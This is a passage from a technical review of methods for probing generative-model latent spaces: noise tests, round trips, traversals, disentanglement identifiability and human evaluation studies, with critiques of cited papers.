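Here $z^{(j)}$ is the code $z$ with a new random value in coordinate $j$, and $h_k$ is coordinate $k$ of the response. The squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2, so the factor of one half gives a fully recovered coordinate a score of 1. Off-diagonal entries show whether changing one coordinate of the code also changes a different coordinate of the response.

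The main test case was a variational autoencoder with 24 coordinates and a KL term weighted four times as heavily as usual. It was trained on 3D-Shapes, a collection of simple computer-drawn scenes that differ in features such as floor colour and the object's size and shape. The diagonal entries split into two clear groups, close to 0 and close to 1. Only two coordinates affected the floor colour. In the plane of those two, the image codes formed ten tight clusters, one for each colour, and codes well outside a cluster still decoded to that cluster's floor colour. Moderate noise in these coordinates would therefore leave the floor colour unchanged, and stronger noise would change it to another of the ten.

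A large mismatch between a code and its response can mark a hole, where the encoder can't interpret the decoder's output. But the size of the mismatch alone isn't a reliable guide, because codes with a lot of ordinary noise also move far in the round trip as the decoder removes the noise. The opposite problem appeared in the paper's toy model, which used two-number codes and was trained on 1,024 points from two intertwined spirals. The mismatch was small where the data lay, but also in some places far from the data. Codes in those places are like a ball balanced on a ridge, which stays where it is unless a push sends it down one side or the other.

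The paper therefore examined how the response changes between neighbouring codes. Arrows drawn from each code to its response converge where the codes contract onto the data. Where the arrows spread apart, there may be a hole. In the spiral model, the arrows converged slightly over most of the latent space. A straight line between two codes crossed from one spiral to the other twice, while a path that kept to the converging regions was much more sensible. On 3D-Shapes, a straight path in one pair of coordinates produced blurred, unrealistic shadows halfway along. In the digit model, the arrows spread apart at the borders between digits, so these holes are jumps in the decoder's output and not necessarily regions that lack training data.

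The round trip measures whether the encoder and decoder agree, not whether the output still matches the input. If noise turns a 3 into a clean 8, the encoder gives the 8 a code close to the disturbed one, so the mismatch is small. To detect the error, the experimenter has to compare the response with the original code of the 3. Experimenters also need labeled images to identify what a coordinate stands for with this method. Mapping the responses over a grid is practical only for two coordinates at a time. The experiments used small models and mostly synthetic images.

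### Output variance as a sign of uncertainty

Networks that convert one kind of medical scan into another can invent anatomy. In *What can we learn about a generated image corrupting its latent representation?*, Tomczak, Gupta and colleagues (2022) wanted to use the noise test to warn doctors which converted images to distrust. They worked with TarGAN, which converts between CT scans and two types of MRI scan, T1 and T2. They hypothesized that the better the code, the less corrupting it changes the output.

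They encoded a scan, made ten noisy copies of its code and decoded each copy. The code consists of several grids of numbers, called channels, and they scaled the noise to the spread of each channel. Their formula multiplies the channel's variance by 3, but the accompanying text describes the same quantity as a standard deviation. The noise was therefore strong, at either 1.7 or 3 times each channel's spread. They left the empty background of the scans undisturbed.

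They used the variance of the ten outputs to measure uncertainty, and the mutual information between each noisy output and the output without noise to measure confidence. Mutual information here means how well the brightness of a pixel in one picture predicts the brightness of the same pixel in the other. Both scores compare outputs only with other outputs, so a decoder that ignored its code would draw the same picture ten times and get a variance of zero and the highest possible confidence.

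As a sanity check, Tomczak and colleagues first blacked out a random patch of 50 by 50 pixels in input scans of 256 by 256 pixels. The average variance rose and the average confidence fell in all six conversions, but by very different amounts. In the T2-to-T1 conversion the variance more than doubled, from 0.0045 to 0.0104, while in the T1-to-CT conversion it rose only from 0.0179 to 0.0185. The network had filled the missing patch with plausible healthy tissue, so the problem was not visible in the image itself, but maps of the variance showed high uncertainty there. This is a good result for the method because the noise revealed which part of a recognisable image had no basis in the input.

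The results on real disease were less clear. Tomczak and colleagues ran the network, which had been trained on healthy patients, on CT scans with liver tumours and expected high uncertainty around the tumours. In the examples they show, uncertainty was high only around small tumours in the conversion to T1, where the network had left those tumours out of its output. It reproduced a larger tumour, and all the tumours in the conversion to T2, without any rise in uncertainty. A score that flags omitted tumours could be very useful, but a few example slices aren't enough to tell how often this one does.

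A good test of whether the scores tracked image quality would compare them with a quality rating for each image. Tomczak and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which gives only one number for a whole set of images, but they also had a measure for single images. They trained networks to outline the liver and calculated how well the outline on a converted scan overlapped with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the averages, and its last column shows how strongly confidence correlated with overlap across images.

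| Conversion | Variance | Confidence | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Liver overlap | Correlation of confidence with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT to T1 | 0.0567 | 2.18 | 0.065 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| T2 to T1 | 0.0045 | 2.26 | 0.120 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| CT to T2 | 0.0176 | 2.26 | 0.047 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| T1 to T2 | 0.0022 | 2.03 | 0.060 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| T1 to CT | 0.0179 | 2.77 | 0.065 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
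| T2 to CT | 0.0155 | 2.73 | 0.148 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

For each of the three target types, the source that produced the better images, by both Fréchet distance and liver overlap, also had the higher variance. If a stable output meant a better image, that source should have had the lower variance. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because there are only three such comparisons and the conversions differ in other respects. But the raw variance isn't a sound basis for deciding which of two conversions to trust.

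The evidence is somewhat better within a conversion. A correlation of 0.54 means confidence accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in overlap. But the published correlations are absolute values, so they don't show whether higher confidence went with better or worse outlines. The correlation was also weakest where the outlines were poor, which is where a warning would be most useful. Tomczak and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't correlate with the overlap when the outlining network fails completely. For comparison, they tested a network that also outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty. Its correlations were lower in five of the six conversions, between 0.001 and 0.25.

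### The same noise on different models

Even when experimenters scale the noise to each model's own codes, it can be mild for one model and severe for another. An experiment by Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, shows how large the effect can be. They built an autoencoder whose 512-number code is a sum of nine parts,

$$z = s_1\otimes v_1 + s_2\otimes v_2 + \dots + s_9\otimes v_9.$$

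Each $s_i$ is a fixed random vector of 512 numbers that labels a slot. Each $v_i$ is the slot's content, which the model picks from a learned list of 512 possible vectors. The operation $\otimes$ is circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length. To read a slot, the model applies an approximate inverse of its label to the whole sum, which returns the slot's content plus noise from the other slots. A small network cleans up the result, and the model replaces it with the nearest vector on the learned list. The model then rebuilds the sum from the nine cleaned vectors, and the decoder draws the image from it.

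The researchers hoped each slot would come to represent one feature, such as the colour of a wall. They added bell-curve noise to the codes at signal-to-noise ratios from +20 to −20 decibels and compared each output with the input. The noise is a tenth of the code's typical size at +20 decibels, equal to it at 0 decibels, and ten times that size at −20 decibels. They measured success by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels each time the average squared pixel error falls to a tenth of its previous value.

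The experiments compared five models on four image collections, including 3D-Shapes. Two of the models, $\beta$-VAE and $\beta$-TCVAE, are variational autoencoders with extra penalties. The other three, VQ-VAE, QLAE and the new model, restrict their codes to values from learned lists. The new model did best overall. It and VQ-VAE kept far more of the image than the other three, and the gap between these two was small on most collections.

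These noise levels are relative to the size of each model's own codes, but the codes differ in length. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues gave each model one and a half times as many latent units as the data had varying features. In the $\beta$-VAE a unit is a single number, so a collection with six features gets a code of nine numbers. In the new model the units add up to a code of 512 numbers. The channel formula gives an upper limit on the information that survives in each case:

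| Signal-to-noise ratio | 9 coordinates | 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| +20 decibels | 30 bits | 1,700 bits |
| 0 decibels | 4.5 bits | 256 bits |
| −10 decibels | 0.6 bits | 35 bits |
| −20 decibels | 0.06 bits | 3.7 bits |

At 0 decibels, a nine-number code can hold little more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten floor colours, so it can't also specify the rest of the scene. The new model's code contains at most 81 bits even without noise, nine for each slot, and 512 coordinates can hold more than that down to about −6 decibels.

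Length alone could provide a large advantage. Suppose each number in the nine-number code were written 57 times, giving 513 coordinates, and the decoder averaged the copies before drawing the picture. The code would contain the same information, but averaging would reduce the noise power by a factor of 57. The repeated code would therefore tolerate about 17.6 decibels more noise, nearly half of the range the experiment covered. A lead over a $\beta$-VAE in this plot therefore needn't mean that slots and labels make better concepts.

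Noise in the code also affects the models differently. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues attribute VQ-VAE's result to its learned list of entries. VQ-VAE snaps each value to the nearest entry, which corrects errors because noise changes the stored value only if it pushes the value closer to a different entry, and training lets the entries spread far apart. In a $\beta$-VAE, the decoder receives the noise directly. QLAE also restricts its values but did worse than VQ-VAE, which suggests that the spacing of the entries matters as well as the snapping.

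The new model has a further advantage because its clean-up network learns during training to deal with heavy noise. Its designers calculate that reading one slot out of nine already produces noise with nine times the power of the slot's content. If the experimenter adds noise to the sum before the model reads the slots, as the error-correction explanation implies, noise at 0 decibels only doubles the amount the network already had to remove.

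Because the measure compares outputs with inputs, a clean picture of the wrong scene gets a low score. But pixel error is a poor measure of meaning here too, since a wrong floor colour lowers the score far more than a small cube that turns into a ball. The models' scores also differ without noise. On 3D-Shapes, VQ-VAE scored 44.8 decibels and QLAE 36, so each model's drop from its noise-free score would be more informative than the height of its curve.

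### Small noise on the codes of sentences

With text, one can check details exactly, because a changed number or a missing "not" is visible in the output. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used SONAR, a system that encodes a sentence as 1,024 numbers and can decode them back into text. They aimed to detect statements that a body of documents, such as US federal regulations, doesn't support. As a quick check on SONAR, they took two sentences about the cost of a regulation and added noise to each sentence's code ten times. The noise had a length of about 0.03, or 0.001 per coordinate.

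Every version kept the general meaning, and most would look correct to a reader who knew only the topic. All ten versions of the second sentence were still about the estimated annual costs of a proposed rule and included the main estimate of \$29 million. But none reproduced the range around that estimate, which was \$7.7 to \$87 million in the original. Three versions had \$77 to \$87 million, four had \$7.7 to \$8.7 million, and one had \$7,700 to \$8,700. In two versions of the first sentence, discount rates of three and seven percent became rates from three to seven percent.

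The check can't quite establish that noise destroys numbers before it destroys topics, because Kersting and colleagues don't show how SONAR decodes this pair without noise. Its decoding isn't exact even then. In another of their examples, with no noise added, food "at this restaurant" came back as food "in this restaurant". Since the range was wrong in all ten versions, SONAR might have got it wrong without noise too. The noise presumably does explain why the ten versions differ from one another.

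Whether 0.03 is a small disturbance depends on the distances between sentences. The best comparison would be with the typical distance between two unrelated sentences, but the paper's thresholds allow a rougher one. When Kersting and colleagues look for sentences similar to a given one, they accept neighbours up to a distance of 0.3, ten times the length of the noise. Unrelated sentences are presumably further apart than that.

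The main experiment gives a finer scale for judging the size of the noise. In it, a language model rewrote the second sentence of a pair and left the first unchanged. One comparison method takes the step from the first sentence to the second in the rewritten pair and measures its distance from the same step in the closest pair on file. If the closest pair is the original, this is the distance between the old and new second sentences. The method worked best when it accepted distances below 0.04 as faithful rewordings and treated those above 0.15 as changes of meaning. So the noise in the ten trials moved a code about as far as a slight rewording does. It is reassuring, but not surprising, that the gist survived such a small shift. The trials show that meaning is fairly stable very close to one pair of sentences, but they don't test how SONAR arranges sentences with different meanings.

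Kersting and colleagues say that the meaning changed more as the noise increased, up to 0.1. They also tried a much larger disturbance, using the codes of two long sentences about preparing for a journey, one in which careful planning leads to success and one in which poor planning leads to failure. They started at the midpoint between the codes and moved half the distance between them in a random direction. In a space with this many dimensions, the resulting point is about 0.7 times as far from each code as the codes are from each other. The decoded text was close to nonsense, describing a "pernicious intercontinental journey" with obstacle arrangements that were "consequently timeless". It was still grammatical because the decoder had itself learned English syntax.

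Points on the straight line between two sentences gave better results. SONAR decoded the midpoint between a sentence about running in the park and one about walking in the library as a sentence about walking in the park. It decoded the midpoint between a bad restaurant review and a good one as a sentence saying that the food was excellent and the service slow. Both outputs are sensible, and they suggest that parts of the meaning can change separately. But the second contains a claim that neither reviewer made, and a reader couldn't detect this from the wording.

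### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Two sentences with opposite meanings can have codes that are very close together. Kersting and colleagues give the example of a long sentence saying that extra funding may be available. Inserting "very well" after "may" barely changes the meaning, and the cosine similarity between the new code and the original is 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Inserting "not" instead gives a higher similarity, 0.98. If the codes have equal lengths, the distance from the original is 0.20 of that length for the negated sentence and 0.28 for the harmless variant. However, random noise hardly ever moves a code far in any particular direction, including the one that leads to "not", because there are so many directions.

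In the SONAR trials, for example, the noise typically moved a code by only about 0.001 in any given direction. Suppose the decoded meaning changes once the code has moved 0.005 in one particular direction. Random noise would move it that far, five times the typical distance, about once in 3.5 million draws. Someone who knew the direction could change the meaning every time with a perturbation of length 0.005, a sixth of the length of the random noise.

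Ten draws are far too few to detect anything of this kind. Even if all ten had come out perfectly, they would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A million draws would probably still miss the dangerous direction in the example.

The slope formula for small noise gives a general limit on the difference. In a code with $n$ coordinates, random noise of length $r$ changes the output by an average of $r^2\|J\|_F^2/n$ in squared distance. The worst perturbation of the same length puts everything into the steepest direction and changes it by $r^2\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the decoder's slope in that direction. The ratio of the two is

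$$\frac{n\lambda^2}{\|J\|_F^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the decoder is equally steep in every direction and $n$ if the decoder is flat in all but one. A SONAR code has 1,024 dimensions, so a chosen perturbation could have up to 1,024 times the squared effect of random noise, which means moving the output up to 32 times as far.

A text-to-image model replaces each word of a prompt with a list of numbers, called the word's embedding, and the image it draws depends on these embeddings. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) found that, for any word, some small change to its embedding makes an image model draw a recognisable picture of an unrelated concept.

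One can search for such a perturbation by keeping the model fixed and adjusting only the embedding. At each step, one uses the model's gradients to calculate which small change would make the output more like pictures of the target concept, applies it, and pulls the embedding back if it is more than a set distance from the original word's. This search can find the rare direction that random draws miss.

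Despite this finding, a word's embedding can still pass any reasonable random noise test. The test estimates the share of nearby codes that produce the right concept, and that share can be extremely close to 1 even if every neighbourhood contains exceptions. The share is the right measure for a system that has to cope with accidental errors, such as rounding or a noisy connection. But people who take a successful noise test as evidence of meaningful concepts often mean something stronger, that the whole region around "cat" stands for cats, and a single deliberately chosen perturbation is enough to refute that.

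The model's vocabulary is a finite list with one embedding for each entry, so ordinary prompts never contain the points in between, and training did little to constrain what the model draws from them. A strange image from a perturbed embedding may therefore reflect this untrained region rather than a flaw in the embedding of "cat", which still reliably produces cats. That is a fair defence of the word, but the same reasoning applies to random noise, which also lands between the entries. If we discount strange outputs there as evidence against the concept, we should also give little weight to sensible ones.

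## Changing one direction at a time and asking people what they see

Random noise can't show that a particular coordinate of a code stands for a concept, because noise of equal strength in every coordinate has no preferred direction. Suppose we rotate every code with a rotation matrix $R$ and add a first step to the decoder that undoes the rotation, $D'(z) = D(R^{-1}z)$. The noise test on the new model then gives

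$$D'(Rz+\sigma\varepsilon) = D(z+\sigma R^{-1}\varepsilon).$$

Rotating bell-curve noise $\varepsilon$ to get $R^{-1}\varepsilon$ doesn't change its distribution, so both models produce the same outputs with the same probabilities at every noise level. Their coordinates are still different. A coordinate that controlled only colour in the original model may control a mixture of colour, size and position in the rotated one.

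A traversal changes one coordinate of the representation at a time and decodes the results, so the pictures depend on the choice of coordinates. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each coordinate controls one factor of variation, and papers that claim this often show a traversal for each coordinate.

### Size, colour and a rotation of 45 degrees

Imagine a collection of computer-drawn tomatoes that differ only in size and in colour, from green to red, with the two varying independently. An ideal encoder records size as $z_1$ and colour as $z_2$, and each follows a standard bell curve. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives

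$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new code contains the same information, because the size is $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and the colour is $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$. Its coordinates are independent and have variance one, so they fit the usual prior as well as the old ones did. But raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both size and colour by about 0.71, so its traversal runs from a small green tomato to a large red one. Raising $u_2$ makes the tomatoes smaller and redder.

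Large tomatoes in this collection are green as often as they are red, so "ripening" is just a convenient name for the first row's mixture of size and colour, which is one of infinitely many. Even so, a viewer might well use that name and conclude that the network has learned the concept.

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, show the same effect on 3D-Shapes. They start with a code in which one coordinate controls the wall colour and another controls the floor colour. Rotating the code leaves the two coordinates statistically independent, but changing either one now changes both colours.

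### Why images alone can't settle the coordinates

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. Suppose that the true factors $z$ are independent, so that their density is a product $p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^d p(z_i)$, and that there are at least two of them. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ from the set of possible codes to itself such that

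$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for every } u.$$

The first condition means that changing any one true factor changes every coordinate of the new code $f(z)$, so the new code is completely entangled. The second means that the new codes have the same distribution as the old ones. A decoder that first undoes $f$ and then decodes as before therefore produces the same images with the same frequencies. An unsupervised method learns only from the images, so it can't determine which code is the true one.

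The result doesn't require the factors to follow a bell curve. If each factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, one can stretch each coordinate until it follows a bell curve, rotate the code, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues argue that a disentanglement method needs additional assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. They don't conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice. Some of these assumptions can be hidden in the design of a network. For instance, the encoder of a standard variational autoencoder can only add independent noise to each coordinate. If training favours more precise codes for size than for colour, the ideal noise is independent in the original coordinates but correlated in the rotated ones, which biases training somewhat towards the original coordinates. This bias disappears when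 both factors need the same precision.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well such assumptions work. They used six methods, all variational autoencoders with an added penalty, and trained each at six penalty strengths on seven image collections. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. All the models had ten coordinates. The researchers scored them with six measures of disentanglement, which compare the code with the true factors and so need labels or access to the process that generated the images.

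The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in the scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good setting, and no score that could be computed without labels reliably identified the good runs.

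They also tried choosing the settings on one collection and using them on another. With the same measure and the same collection but a new random seed, the chosen settings matched or beat those of a randomly selected model 80.7 percent of the time. The rate fell to 59.3 percent on a different collection, and to 54.9 percent when the measure changed as well.

These results limit how much a printed traversal can prove. If a researcher trains 50 models and publishes rows from the one that looks best, the rows may be accurate, but choosing that model was a form of supervision. The figures come from six methods tested on mostly simple images, so they may not hold for every later method. The measures are also imperfect, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that they don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

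Zhu and colleagues responded to the theorem by explicitly assuming that people's concepts correspond to simple visual changes. Their score adds up how much the picture changes along a traversal, using a network trained on photographs to estimate how different two pictures would look to a person. In the example with walls and floors, the score had its low points exactly where the coordinates lined up with the two colours. They then applied it to 1,800 of Locatello and colleagues' models. Across all the models, its rank correlations with four label-based measures were only 0.15 to 0.49, because a model can score well by leaving out some of the factors. Among models with more than four active coordinates, the correlations rose to between 0.45 and 0.72.

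The assumption therefore helps, but it doesn't favour one of several equally simple descriptions over the others. Zhu and colleagues point out that one can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and that an unsupervised model has no information about which description its users want.

### Matching a target with sliders

The label-based measures compare codes with factors that a programmer chose, so they don't test whether people understand the coordinates. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* by asking people to use the coordinates. Participants saw a generated picture, a target picture and a control for each coordinate, usually a slider. They had to move the controls until the generated picture matched the target, with at least 90 percent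 agreement for simple shapes and curves and 75 percent for handwritten digits. They could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for digits.

For comparison, other participants saw one static picture and guessed whether a hidden coordinate had a low, medium or high value. To help them, they had either traversals, with seven steps from each of five starting points, or eight examples each of low, medium and high values.

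Ross and colleagues first used two collections whose true factors they knew. One was dSprites, a standard set of white figures that differ in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other was Sinelines, a set of curves that each add a straight line to a wave. For each collection, they compared a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a generator built to use the five true factors as its coordinates. They recruited 90 online workers, 15 for each combination of collection and task, and each worker tried all three models.

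Using the sliders, participants matched 75 percent of the dSprites targets with the true factors, 51 percent with the variational autoencoder and 15 percent with the plain autoencoder. On Sinelines, they matched 83, 63 and 34 percent, respectively.

The static pictures did not separate the models clearly, and none of the differences passed the strict threshold that Ross and colleagues used to allow for their 435 statistical tests. With groups of examples on Sinelines, participants even did better on the wrong model, guessing correctly 81 percent of the time for the plain autoencoder but only 65 percent for the true factors.

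Interviews with three students helped to explain this. They matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did. For the autoencoder, the examples in a group sometimes looked so alike that matching was trivial. People did badly on rotation, even though its meaning is obvious, because a shape turned by almost nothing looks like one turned by almost a full circle. With traversals, participants struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position, which changed in the same direction as the row of pictures, but were almost perfect on its vertical position.

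The groups using static and interactive pictures answered different questions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of interactivity. Ross and colleagues deliberately included several features in the static task that they expected to hinder understanding. With 15 people per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that traversals teach people nothing. But the reversed result on Sinelines shows that people can answer questions about a coordinate from static pictures without understanding it.

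In a second study, 105 workers used sliders on models of handwritten digits, with 15 assigned to each of seven models. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network trained so that some of its coordinates can be recovered from the image. The last model in the table was trained with digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit.

| Model | Targets matched, 5 coordinates | Targets matched, 10 coordinates |
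|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 35% |
| Variational autoencoder | 40% | not tested |
| InfoGAN | 51% | not tested |
| $\beta$-TCVAE | 62% | not tested |
| $\beta$-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 71% |

The figure for the ten-number autoencoder probably overstates how well people did with it, because Ross and colleagues excluded participants who matched no targets. They kept only 42 percent of participants for that model, against 88 percent for the labelled model with ten coordinates. The labelled model also had an advantage because choosing the right digit is a large part of the task. The encouraging result for the unlabelled $\beta$-TCVAE is more relevant to unsupervised learning. However, a standard test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.01 for its lead over the plain autoencoder, far above the study's threshold of 0.00011.

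People can also match targets without understanding the controls. Some participants moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement percentage rose. This strategy should work best for models that can draw only a narrow range of pictures, since there are fewer wrong pictures to pass through. Ross and colleagues argue that this can't explain all the results, because people did best on Sinelines with the true-factor generator, which could draw every curve in the collection.

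Ten students also used three of the digit models while thinking aloud, and could write a label beside each control or leave it blank. The five students who tried the plain autoencoder with five coordinates wrote only four labels in total. All five wrote something about rotation or slant for one coordinate of the labelled model. This agreement is good evidence that the coordinate had a stable meaning, because each student had tried the control on several digits.

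### Directions that people have named

Traversals can also follow directions other than the coordinate axes. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) looked for directions that correspond to everyday words, then tested those directions on new pictures. Their work is perhaps the best argument for traversals.

They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network trained on photographs of 365 kinds of place. Random directions tend to change many things at once, so they searched for directions that left one of the generator's layers almost unchanged. They took 64 random codes, found 20 directions for each, and applied every direction to four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. Online workers then compared the pictures before and after each change and wrote 5,120 descriptions of the differences.

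A typical description mentioned several changes, such as more snow and a darker sky. To find a direction for each word, the researchers solved

$$\min_E\ \|WE-D\|_F^2+\lambda\|E\|_F^2.$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction that workers described, and the matching row of $W$ has a 1 for every word in the description and 0 elsewhere. The rows of $E$ are the unknown directions for single words. The first term makes the directions for the words in a description add up to approximately the direction described, and the second keeps the word directions from getting too large. If many descriptions mention snow, what their directions have in common becomes the direction for "snow".

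This method avoids the rotation problem. Rotating the latent space turns $D$ into $DR$ and the solution $E$ into $ER$, so the direction for "snow" rotates too and still produces the same pictures. The words provide information that, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem, the images alone can't.

New participants saw a starting picture and four altered versions of it. One version used the direction for a given word and the others used directions for other words. Participants had to choose the version that matched the given word, and guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. They chose correctly 66 percent of the time with new starting codes but the same kind of scene. When the word directions came from one kind of scene and the pictures from another, they were right only 39 percent of the time according to the paper's table, although Schwettmann and colleagues describe this result as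 a majority. Participants also did better than chance, at 44 percent, when a picture combined two words.

Accuracy varied widely between words. In kitchens, everyone recognised "red" and "blue", but only 13 percent chose correctly for "wall" and "table". Across the most frequent words, accuracy was 79 percent for attributes (nearly all about colour or light), 64 percent for objects, and 47 percent for words about geometry, such as "larger" or "angle". The network therefore has reliable directions for some words, but a row labelled "table" may not match its label.

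To compare how readily people describe random and selected changes, Schwettmann and colleagues also collected ten descriptions for each of 600 random directions and each of 600 directions they had selected. The descriptions' similarity in meaning scored 0.375 for random directions and 0.393 for selected ones. A score based on shared wording was higher for the random directions.

People can describe the difference between two pictures even if the direction has no general meaning, and they often agree because they are looking at the same difference. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the direction does elsewhere in the latent space. The 66 percent result is much better evidence because it came from starting points that weren't used to write the descriptions. This explanation also fits the students' decision to leave the descriptions of most of the autoencoder's sliders blank,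 since they had seen the effects on several digits and didn't have to write anything.

### What a single row leaves out

A single row of pictures can mislead even if every viewer describes it correctly. Suppose moving along a direction adds snow from only a third of starting points. If a researcher makes ten rows from random starting points, there is a 98 percent chance that snow appears in at least one, and the researcher can print only that row. Readers need to know how the researcher chose the starting points, or to see rows from several random ones.

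The range of the traversal matters too. Zhu and colleagues compute their score for values from −4 to 4. Under a standard bell curve, a value falls outside −2 to 2 about once in 22 draws and outside −4 to 4 only about once in 16,000, so the pictures at either end can show changes that almost never occur in the model's normal output. But if the range is too narrow, it may stop just before a smooth change in colour turns into a sudden change of shape. Ross and colleagues set the limits of most of their sliders to the lowest and highest values among codes of real images, which is reasonable when such codes exist.

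Even a coordinate with a perfectly clear meaning may have no effect from some starting points. Sinelines shows this well, because its curves follow the formula

$$x_t = z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5).$$

The coordinate $z_4$ sets the frequency of the wave, and $z_3$ sets its height. If $z_3$ is zero, changing $z_4$ does nothing, and the traversal is a row of identical straight lines. If the starting point is a tall wave, changing $z_4$ alters the curve a lot.

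### Combinations that training left out

A traversal holds the other coordinates fixed, often at values from a familiar image, so it doesn't test whether a model can combine its concepts in new ways. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, tested this by leaving whole groups of combinations out of training. On dSprites, for example, they left out every image with a square in the right half. The training set still included squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on both sides. If the code represents shape and position as separate concepts, the model should handle a square on the right.

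To get highly disentangled models, the researchers gave them extra guidance. Each model received two images and an instruction naming one factor, and had to draw the first image with that factor copied from the second. The typical models they report usually scored above 0.95 out of 1 for alignment between coordinates and factors.

The models nevertheless failed on the missing combinations. Given a square on the right, they typically drew a recognisable but wrong shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct position.

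This error could come from the encoder, which might give the unseen square the wrong code, or from the decoder, which might draw the right code wrongly. In a disentangled code, one can work out the right code by taking the value for "square" from squares on the left and the value for the position from other shapes on the right. Montero and colleagues compared the actual codes with these expected ones. On dSprites, and on a similar test with 3D-Shapes, the encoder had moved the unseen combinations towards codes from training. The round-trip check could miss this error, just as it can miss a 3 that noise has turned into an 8.

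They confirmed the encoder's role in two other ways. They trained encoders without decoders to predict the true factors directly, and these made similar errors. They also trained a complete model on every combination of factors, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The decoder had already learned to generate all of them, so the failures that followed had to come from the encoder.

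Models succeeded on unseen pairs of wall and floor colours, which affect separate parts of the picture, but failed when an object's shape was combined with its position or colour, because both factors then affect the same pixels. Clean traversals of wall and floor colours therefore don't show that a model could also handle shape and position.

Decoders can fail in a similar way even when their codes are perfect. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks without an encoder to draw a single bright spot from its exact horizontal and vertical coordinates. The training images covered every horizontal and every vertical position but included no spots in a central square. Given coordinates in that square, the networks drew several spots, some in the right column and others in the right row. Liang and colleagues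 found that the output was roughly a blend of training images that shared one coordinate with the missing spot.

Changing the network or the training images so that the decoder learned to draw each coordinate separately could largely overcome the problem. Without such changes, the quality of a traversal depends on where it starts. Moving the spot up and down near the left edge should give a perfect row of images, because training covered all those positions, but the same change in the middle of the picture would break the spot into several.

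## Decoders trained afterwards to turn representations into images

Many widely used image encoders have no decoder. Image classifiers, for example, are trained only to output class labels. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, usually have no decoder either. In a common design, the network receives altered copies of one photograph, such as a cropped copy and one with different colours, and learns to give them similar codes while keeping the codes of different photographs apart. To see what such codes contain, researchers freeze the encoder, compute its codes for a large set of images, and train a separate decoder to turn the codes back into images.

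The network itself never uses this decoder, so a good picture shows at most what the code contains.

### One code, many samples

If a decoder returns a single image for each code, a viewer can't tell which details came from the code and which the decoder supplied. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) therefore used a representation-conditioned diffusion model, which can generate many different images from one code.

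1. The frozen encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code $h$.
2. The training program adds noise to the photograph.
3. The diffusion model receives the noisy photograph together with $h$ and learns to predict the noise.
4. After training, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, while $h$ stays fixed.

Decoding the same code with new starting noise produces a new image. In most of the experiments, $h$ was a list of 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The decoder didn't use the labels.

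Bordes and colleagues infer that the code contains the features all the samples share, and that the encoder has discarded the features that vary. For example, if ten samples generated from the code for a photograph of a dog on grass show the same breed in the same pose against different backgrounds, the code seems to contain the breed and pose but not the background.

Both halves of this rule have exceptions. All ten dogs will have two ears whether or not the code contains the number of ears, because nearly every dog in the training photographs had two. A feature can also vary even though the code contains it, because the decoder failed to use that part of the code. One can rule out the problem with the ears by changing a feature in the input and checking whether the samples change with it.

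Bordes and colleagues ran this check on several self-supervised networks. They zoomed in on a photograph, shifted it vertically, made it greyscale or changed its colours, and decoded the representation of each version. The decoded images reflected the changes in size and colour but not the vertical shift. This contradicts the common belief that these networks ignore all the alterations their training taught them to treat as unimportant.

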